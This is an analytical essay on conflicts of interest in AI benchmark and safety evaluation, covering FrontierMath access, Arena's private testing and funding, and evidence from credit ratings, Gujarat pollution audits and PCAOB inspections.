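In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, meaning no sign that OpenAI had tuned the model to the problems the company had. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither difference was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro.

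These results are reassuring but not conclusive. If a model does much better on the held-out problems, which its developer never saw, those problems are probably easier, and that could hide a modest benefit from access. The gap in Tiers 1–3 suggests such a benefit. But the held-out part of those tiers has only 53 problems, so chance could move the gap by about 15 points either way. The true advantage could be anywhere from zero to more than 20 points.

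Ordinary mistakes turned out to be a bigger problem for FrontierMath, which OpenAI had paid for, than any proven bias. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed similar. It lists Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's main rival Anthropic, in first place with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

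### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised in January 2025 to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. It now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and the pages link to a conflict-of-interest statement.

Epoch AI still works for companies whose models it ranks. It lists paid or collaborative projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It then published a FrontierMath Tier 4 score of 2%, adding that technical failures had affected eight of the 48 problems. A maintainer under its client's influence would have wanted to withhold such a low score, though one case doesn't prove that fees never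 matter.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer benchmark of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so no sponsor can see the solutions in advance. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The choice of problems and computing budget can still favour one developer over another.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

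Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Arena then estimates a strength for each model from all the votes, using a method called the Bradley-Terry model. If two models have strengths a and b, the first should beat the second with probability

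a / (a + b).

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in 75% of votes. Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 10-point lead only about 51%. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly if they have opponents in common, the votes are a fair sample, and the kinds of request stay much the same.

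*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and argued that Arena broke these conditions in ways that favoured large developers. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, objected mainly to private testing on Arena, which let developers enter unreleased models under false names, see the results, and decide what to release. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic labs had none. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to anyone, and that large labs tested more models because they built more.

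### How much the best of many variants gains

Publishing only the best of several scores raises the expected published score even if all the variants are equally good. Say a developer tests two variants that both have a true score of 1,400, and luck in the voting makes each equally likely to measure 1,390 or 1,410. A single variant would average 1,400. The better of the two scores is 1,410 three times out of four, so the published score would average 1,405.

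The errors roughly follow a bell curve and shrink as votes accumulate. The standard error of a score is about 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and about 6 after 3,000. The expected gain is the standard error multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
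|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the last figure in the table. Singh and colleagues reported much larger but inconsistent effects, about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary and about 50 for 20 in their description of the simulation. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation mixed luck with real differences in quality between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The objection seems right about the size of the bias.

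The paper also reports a test on the real leaderboard, in which the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. They did, and with intervals that wide, two identical models would score about 12 points apart on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this kind of luck.

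The bias fades if Arena keeps collecting votes. The highest-scoring of 27 variants, after 1,000 votes each, starts about 22 points too high, and another 3,000 votes would cut the excess in its combined score to about 5 or 6. By then the developer has already launched the model, and bets on that week's leaderboard have been settled.

Private testing has almost certainly raised some launch scores, perhaps by 10 or 20 points. That could change the order of models near the top but could hardly make a poor model look good. Fees for Arena's evaluation service can't explain the private testing, because Singh and colleagues observed it in early 2025 and Arena didn't sell that service until September. Arena may have allowed the testing because it wanted large developers to keep supplying their models, and Singh and colleagues suspect that concessions to those developers accumulated over time.

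Llama 4 raised a different problem, because Meta entered a version on Arena that was customised to win votes and that people could not download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public inspection, added the downloadable version and announced a change of policy. The public score was for the wrong product, but the developer was responsible for that, and the maintainer corrected it.

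### Unequal data

Developers whose models appear in more contests see more of the requests people send. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka.

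Arena called part of this misleading and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper's total is similar, at 38.6%, but it counts fully open-source models, with 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. Arena doesn't deny that it shows the best models more often, and says it does so to give users a better experience.

To find out whether such data helps, the authors trained three copies of a small Cohere model with the same number of training steps. They varied only how much of the training material came from Arena, then compared the copies with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena:

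| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Arena replied that an AI judge, not people, had scored ArenaHard, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The paper had already partly addressed this objection by noting that ArenaHard rankings correlate very highly with Arena's and that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The experiment makes it likely that a developer with more Arena data could raise its score without making its model generally better, but it doesn't show that any developer did so.

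Removing models may add to the imbalance. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be dropped. A dropped model's score is still based on old contests, even if people have since started asking for things it does well. In their simulation of four models, dropping one halfway through changed the order of the rest, but they had chosen the models' strengths and weaknesses themselves.

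### How maintainers earn money now

Arena became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses that September. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Arena's sales rose from an annual rate of $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In January 2026 it raised $150 million from investors including Felicis, the University of California's investment arm and Andreessen Horowitz, as LMArena (2026) announced.

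This is a bigger conflict than the one Singh and colleagues studied. Customers pay for what they use, so a large lab that disliked its public ranking could cut its spending within weeks. Arena's chief executive said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training models. A customer might therefore buy analysis of what Arena's voters like, train its next model to suit them, and rise on the leaderboard without Arena changing any scores.

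Other maintainers have similar ties. Design Arena, a smaller rival, earns most of its revenue from private evaluations and preference data for AI developers, according to Sacra. Scale AI, which helped create the difficult general test Humanity's Last Exam, also helps developers refine their models, according to The Next Web. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, launched a cybersecurity index built from "partner-contributed and open benchmarks". Its partners include IBM and NVIDIA, which also build models, so a company could supply part of a test used to rank its own models.

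Arena has tightened some of its rules. It now keeps a public list of retired models. In its 2025 reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April 30, applies the label after any anonymous test but says only that it will last until there are "enough" fresh votes. Developers that show a model early must also confirm in writing that it is the one they intend to release.

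A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, admits only models available to the public worldwide. It also drops a line that let developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), and is vaguer about how often Arena shows each model. The April text mentioned extra contests for new and leading models, while the later one allows "adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

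Neither version adopts the two changes that would do most to stop developers publishing only their best score. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants can be tested at a time, for example to three. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and the number they may test depends only on Arena's capacity. Arena still shares the conversations from these tests with the developer.

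### Evidence that would settle the matter

Arena could measure the bias from private testing with data it already has. For each model, it could compare the score at launch with a score based only on later votes, and then compare the average drop for models that were tested anonymously before launch with the drop for those that weren't. If scores fell by 15 points more on average for the privately tested models, that difference would be a direct estimate of the bias. If Arena also published how many variants of each model were tested, readers could check whether the drop grew with the number of variants, as it should if luck is the cause.

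The effect of Arena's fees is harder to isolate. A researcher could compare a developer's Arena scores with its scores on a benchmark it doesn't pay for, before and after it became an Arena customer, but only if Arena disclosed who its customers are and when they signed up. If the developer's Arena scores rose relative to the other benchmark, the cause might be training on the feedback it bought, so the researcher would also need to rerun Arena's published calculation on the raw votes to check for tampering.

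Scores that developers measure or pay for can be checked by having someone else test the same model on the same tasks. The o3 comparison was not such a check, because the model, the computing and probably the problems had all changed. A useful study would compare many pairs of scores with all three held fixed, and would include evaluators that developers fund as well as ones they don't. If the developer-funded scores were consistently higher, differences in method could no longer plausibly explain the gap.

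Epoch could use rival developers' models as a control to check whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath helped its models. For example, an OpenAI model might solve 60% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 45% of the held-out ones, a gap of 15 points. If models from Anthropic and Google, which have neither set, showed a gap of 12 points, most of OpenAI's gap would come from a difference in difficulty, and only 3 points could come from access. For future benchmarks, Epoch could randomly choose which problems a sponsor may see, so that neither set would be systematically harder.

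## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Economists have compared bond ratings and factory pollution audits from evaluators paid by different parties. Later defaults can show whether a bond rating was too generous, and a second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney. The best of these studies randomly varied who chose and paid the auditors, then sent other people to repeat the measurements.

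### S&P starts charging issuers

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In between, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and the two agencies often rated the same bond.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too and left the gap in place.

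S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. If S&P had relaxed its standards for everyone, the ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

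The study covers only one switch by one agency, half a century ago. It also can't show which agency was right before 1974, since S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying. Issuers that pay for ratings may also share private information with the agency, which could justify some higher ratings.

### Bigger clients get better ratings

The mortgage boom gave rating agencies more to lose by displeasing a client. To create a structured security, a bank divides a pool of loans into slices called tranches, and the lowest tranche takes losses first. The bank wants as much of the pool as possible rated AAA because investors accept less interest on AAA debt.

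Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are structured securities often built from other mortgage securities. A leading agency used a model to calculate how much of each deal deserved an AAA rating, but it frequently gave that rating to a larger share. The deals that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If the analysts had been adding useful information missing from the model, the adjustments should not have predicted trouble. But the study has no comparison group of analysts paid by someone else, and overconfidence about house prices might explain some of the same mistakes.

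Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, came closer to isolating the commercial motive. They measured how much structured debt each issuer gave each agency to rate in the twelve months around a deal, so they could compare how agencies with different amounts at stake treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more of this business than it gave Fitch, the third large agency, between 1999 and 2011. Efing and Hau also controlled for cash reserves, guarantees and late payments on the underlying loans.

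The main sample has 1,404 deal-agency pairs from 672 deals, 620 of them European. The paper converts each deal's ratings into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for such ratings. By its calculation, an issuer that gave an agency about four times as much business got ratings that implied 41% less extra interest, or about 34% if the logarithmic estimate is converted exactly. On an average deal, 41% equals about 4 basis points. The favours were larger for complicated deals with many tranches, and during the boom years of 2004 to 2006.

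Cause and effect could run the other way, because an issuer may send more work to an agency that already rates its deals favourably. That would be rating shopping rather than a favour to an existing client. Having a third party assign the agency would prevent both, so the uncertainty matters less for reform than for deciding whom to blame.

Ichimura (2009), summarising Benmelech and Dlugosz's *The Credit Rating Crisis*, reports more direct evidence of rating shopping. By January 2008, tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded, and their downgrades were more severe. Shopping would produce this pattern, but researchers don't see the ratings that issuers turned down, and the deals with one rating may have been worse to begin with.

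An evaluator's owners can matter as well as its clients. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did, and the difference grew with the size and length of the investment. This supports the worry about AI evaluators whose backers own shares in developers, although a large shareholder has more formal power over a company than a donor has over a charity.

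### Adding competitors

Many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve ratings. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to see how Moody's and S&P responded to the competition.

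Their ratings of companies rose in industries where Fitch gained market share. An increase of about 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a rise in ratings equivalent to moving one company in five up a single step, such as from A− to A. With more detailed controls for each company's finances, the estimate fell to one in nine. For individual bonds, it was one in 17.

The ratings also became less useful for predicting defaults. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, when Fitch's market share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Companies' accounts predicted default equally well in both cases, so Fitch does not seem to have grown mainly in industries that were hard to judge.

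Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation for the change. An agency protects its reputation to earn profits later. Competition reduces those profits, so the agency has less future business to lose, and L in the condition for shading falls. Rating shopping can't explain the change, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in America whether or not the issuer pays.

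Other researchers dispute the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2016), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. It reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, gained share. The effect of competition may depend on which agency is competing.

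The effect of competition may also depend on who pays the competitor. Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, charges investors. Xia's *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them, using about 12,000 observations of 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk, according to CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014). S&P seemed to respond only if Egan-Jones had given the company a lower rating than S&P had, which suggests that S&P was afraid of looking lenient.

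Egan-Jones didn't choose companies at random, so it may have started covering some of them just when S&P would have examined them more closely anyway. But there is similar evidence from China. In *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023) cite research on China Bond Rating, an agency that combines payment by investors with a public-utility model. The research found that nine agencies paid by issuers inflated their ratings less after China Bond Rating entered the market in 2010.

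Inspectors may become more lenient when customers choose among them, as vehicle testing illustrates. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett and colleagues studied emissions tests by private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state limits what garages may charge for a test, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete for customers. The garages were not located at random, so local differences in cars or drivers could explain part of the pattern.

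### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution board. The factory picks and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

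Nobody trusted the audits. Factories and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), but properly measuring a textile plant's pollution cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test new audit rules in an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 plants under the new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 continued as before.

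| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Backchecks | None announced | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Engineering colleges did the backchecks by measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

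Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges backcheck plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the colleges', fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

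Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported that 29% of readings met the standard. The new rules lowered this by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard if the plant was under the new rules. Better auditors choosing to join the experiment therefore can't explain the fall.

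The new rules did not end false reporting. For particulates, 39% of auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

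The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system widened the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. In each year, 26 to 36% of plants in either group filed no audit, but adjusting for this left the main reporting results much the same.

### Separating the parts of the experiment

The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payer, the size of the fee and the chance of getting caught, all at the same plants. The lottery shows that the package worked as a whole, but not how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues judged the sample too small to test the parts separately. Even without the fee increase, testing every combination of assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy pay would have meant 16 groups of about 30 plants each.

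Some of these measures would probably do little alone. If a central pool pays but the plant chooses the auditor, auditors can still win work by being lenient. Backchecks alone may not prevent this, because lenient auditors may still gain more customers than they lose. If a lottery assigns auditors but the fee is too low, they can't afford to take the samples. A higher fee without backchecks might make cheating more profitable.

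Auditors reported more pollution under the new rules from the start of the first year, before there was any bonus for accuracy. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season might have contributed.

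Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks help. Audit firms with a recently backchecked client became more accurate at plants under the usual system, where they had not previously expected checks. This makes sense if p, the chance of exposure, had been close to zero. The condition for shading predicts that each of the other parts would help too.

### When the new payer also wants a lenient result

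Having someone other than the tested company pay the evaluator helps only if the new payer wants accurate results. Investors have a reason to want accurate credit ratings because they lose money if a borrower defaults. But investors who already own a bond may not want it downgraded, since a downgrade could reduce its price or force them to sell. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends".

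*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment by Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li in which graduate business students acted as rating analysts and rated a company. All the students saw the output of a rating model. They rated the company higher if they were told that an important client would gain from its doing well, and lower if they were told that the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller if the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to notice it.

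The experiment's participants were students with no careers to protect, but the situation they faced was realistic. In January 2013, the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones partly for claiming not to know whether its subscribers had bet for or against particular securities, when its staff knew some clients' positions. In at least three cases, that information reached the founder, who was also the main analyst. The experiment also lends some support to the worry that donors who fear AI could push evaluations towards alarming conclusions.

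Regulation can give investors another reason to want high ratings. Insurers and banks have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they may prefer a bond with a good rating and a high yield, even if the yield suggests that the bond is riskier than its rating indicates. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would suit these investors.

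Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with the three big issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. Compared with Egan-Jones, S&P was stricter and more accurate, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Agencies also differ in skill, staff and access to information, so this finding is compatible with the study of S&P's switch in 1974. Knowing who paid for a rating is therefore a poor substitute for checking the agency's record.

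Investor-paid ratings are also hard to sell, because an agency has to stop subscribers from sharing them. Becker and Milbourn note that issuers began paying for ratings around the time cheap photocopying made this difficult. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), investors who benefit from ratings without paying help to keep accurate investor-paid agencies from taking over the market.

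A public authority can also want a lenient answer. American insurance regulators used to rely on credit ratings to decide how much capital insurers had to hold against mortgage securities. Starting in 2009, after the financial crisis, they replaced the ratings with loss estimates commissioned from outside investment firms. As reformers had wanted, issuers no longer chose or paid the people assessing these securities.

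The new system nevertheless let insurers hold much less capital, because it covered the losses that the firms expected but removed most of the cushion against unexpected ones. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that insurers then became more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, and bought more of the risky new mortgage securities. This could have happened even if the loss estimates were unbiased. The regulators had removed the issuers' influence over the measurement, but insurers still benefited from a lenient rule about how to use it. A government could likewise commission honest tests of AI models and undo their value by setting the threshold for action too high.

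### What this supports for AI

These studies make it reasonable to expect some bias when a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, even without proof of it in AI. If evaluating AI resembles rating structured debt, the bias may be largest in complicated evaluations for the biggest clients. It may also be hard to detect, because an evaluator could help a developer without calling its model harmless. The evaluator could place the model just below the level that requires stronger safeguards, as auditors in Gujarat did when they reported particulate readings just below the legal limit.

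The evidence is stronger for changing both who chooses the evaluator and who pays it than for changing only who pays. METR takes no fees, but a developer can still decide whether to invite it back. A common fund would leave the same problem if developers could choose evaluators from its list. Franken's plan for rating agencies came closer to the Gujarat rules, but issuers would still have paid the agencies, and the plan had no routine backchecks.

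The fee also has to cover careful work. If developers could hire the cheapest evaluator that satisfied the law, some evaluators might stop running the expensive tests. Evaluators should be paid whether or not the developer likes or publishes the result. Efing and Hau quote the SEC as saying that credit rating agencies typically got paid only if they issued the rating. Duflo and colleagues report that New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment in 2008.

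Requiring developers to hire several evaluators would not reliably fix the problem, because each might still compete to be invited back. Adding one evaluator with different funding could do more. If S&P responded to Egan-Jones because it feared looking lenient, a developer's usual evaluator might also be more careful knowing that a publicly funded one would test the same model.

These effects could be weaker in AI evaluation than in pollution auditing. The experiment had 42 audit firms available in its first year, far more than there are frontier AI evaluators to assign by lottery. Pollution auditors also follow standard procedures, so backchecks can detect false readings more easily than they could in AI evaluation, where methods vary.

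### A trial with AI evaluators

A foundation or public institute could run a trial using small tests with fixed methods, such as whether a model's safeguards block a set list of harmful requests. For each test, one lottery would decide whether the developer or the organisers chose the evaluator, and another would decide who paid the same flat fee:

| | Developer pays | Common fund pays |
|---|---|---|
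| Developer chooses | Usual arrangement | Only the payer changes |
| Lottery chooses | Only the choice changes | Both change |

A separate team would rerun every test without knowing which group it belonged to. The organisers would tell all the evaluators the same thing about these reruns, so that fear of getting caught didn't differ between groups. The organisers would count how often an evaluator's result favoured the developer by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Ideally, each evaluator would work in all four groups, so that differences in skill could not explain the result.

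Suppose evaluators chosen by developers reported results that were too favourable in 30% of tests, and evaluators chosen by lottery did so in 10%. The trial would need about 62 tests of each kind, or 124 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The same 124 tests could also measure the effect of who pays, because each payer would cover half of them. If the lottery only reduced the rate from 30% to 20%, the trial would need nearly 600 tests. It would need even more if results from the same evaluator or developer tended to be similar.

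Nearly 600 tests is more than three times the number of outside evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found in developers' system cards. A trial of realistic size could therefore detect an effect as large as the one in Gujarat, but it might miss a smaller one that still mattered. The trial would also have to stop developers from withdrawing after learning which evaluator they had drawn. Otherwise the harshest evaluators would lose the most tests, and the remaining results would understate the lottery's effect.

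## Do inspections, liability, rotation and bans on side business work?

Nobody assigns AI evaluators by lottery yet, and Illinois will let developers keep choosing and paying their auditors when its law takes effect in 2028. In accounting and credit rating, clients have chosen and paid their evaluators for decades, and inspections, lawsuits, rotation and limits on other business are meant to contain the conflict of interest. Most of these rules came in large packages such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed many things at once for every auditor in the country. To isolate the effect of one rule, researchers look for people it reached later than others or never reached.

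An auditor who starts issuing more warnings may be working more carefully or may just be frightened, so more warnings are an improvement only if they go to the companies that deserve them.

### Inspection

The PCAOB, the American board that inspects auditors, inspected most American audit firms before it got to most foreign ones. In a 2020 paper, *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used this staggered start to study how investors react to profit announcements. A company's share price moves when its profits surprise investors, and it should move further if investors trust the accounts.

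Suppose the shares of companies A and B both rise 2% on similar good news. Inspectors then visit A's auditor but not yet B's. Afterwards, the same kind of news lifts A's shares by 2.6% and B's by 2.2%. Anything that affected both companies, such as a calmer market, accounts for 0.2 points of the 0.6-point increase in A's reaction, which leaves 0.4 points for the inspection. If B's reaction also grows after inspectors visit its auditor, coincidence becomes a poor explanation. The subtraction works only if both companies' reactions would have changed by the same amount without the inspection.

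Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news after public inspection began. This is evidence that investors trusted the accounts more, which they might have done even if the audits were no better.

Some governments barred American inspectors, even though auditors in those countries were checking companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors whom it could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings, which tell investors that a company may not survive the coming year. They also reported serious weaknesses in companies' financial controls more often, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, so lasting differences between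 the countries are unlikely to explain these results.

The possibility of inspection seems to improve audits, and an actual inspection adds to the effect. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examines companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. After an auditor's first inspection, audits of these companies improved beyond what the threat of inspection alone had achieved. The auditors apparently changed how they worked for all clients, not just the American-listed ones whose audits inspectors might review.

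Every auditor of a listed company in the United States faces inspection, so there is no uninspected group there for comparison. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, instead used differences in how harsh the inspection reports were. They studied 13,933 opinions that auditors gave between 2010 and 2013 on companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. For each report on an audit firm, they calculated the share of inspected audits in which inspectors had found faulty work on controls. They then examined the opinions the firm gave between that report and the next, allowing for fixed differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

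Audit firms that received harsher inspection reports became more willing to give clients adverse opinions. As the share of faulty audits rose from 2.7% (the 10th percentile) to 38.5% (the 90th), the chance that a client would get an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. Criticism of other parts of the firms' work had no such effect, which suggests that the harsher reports did more than make auditors nervous.

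To test whether the extra adverse opinions went to the right companies, DeFond and Lennox looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts, which must have had weak controls. These companies also received more adverse opinions after their auditors had been criticised, and the link between bad accounts and adverse opinions did not weaken. This is helpful but not decisive, because an auditor that gave adverse opinions more readily to every company could produce much the same pattern. The evidence on fees is more persuasive. Audit fees rose after critical reports, at least at the large firms that the board inspects every year, as they should if auditors were doing more work.

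Inspection still left most of the problem unsolved. In 2010, the Big Four accounting firms gave adverse opinions to 3.8% of the clients whose accounts later needed correcting. By 2013 the figure was 9.0%, so about nine in ten of these companies still got a clean opinion. One reason may be that inspectors judged whether an auditor had gathered enough evidence and never concluded that its opinion was wrong. In contrast, the colleges that checked Gujarat's pollution auditors measured the chimneys again. Inspectors of AI evaluators would likewise learn more by rerunning some of the tests than by only reading the files.

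### When the inspector changes

The share of Big Four audits with faulty work on controls rose from 3.8% in 2010 to 32.7% in 2013, according to DeFond and Lennox. Closer inspection probably explains most of the rise, because the board had told its inspectors to look harder at this part of the work, and audits are very unlikely to have become nine times worse in three years.

Something similar may now be happening in reverse. President Trump's SEC replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it shrink its staff. In August 2026 the board published its latest reports on the Big Four. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) compares them with earlier years, counting audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion:

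| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, Big Four | Deficient audits, Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

Extending the earlier trend would have given a Big Four rate of 14 to 17% for 2025. The post puts the odds of such a large drop happening by luck at one in 14,000. It suggests that the overseers have become lax but describes this as speculation, and the firms may have improved. In March 2025 the board published a staff study explaining that year's better results, but it offered no explanation this time.

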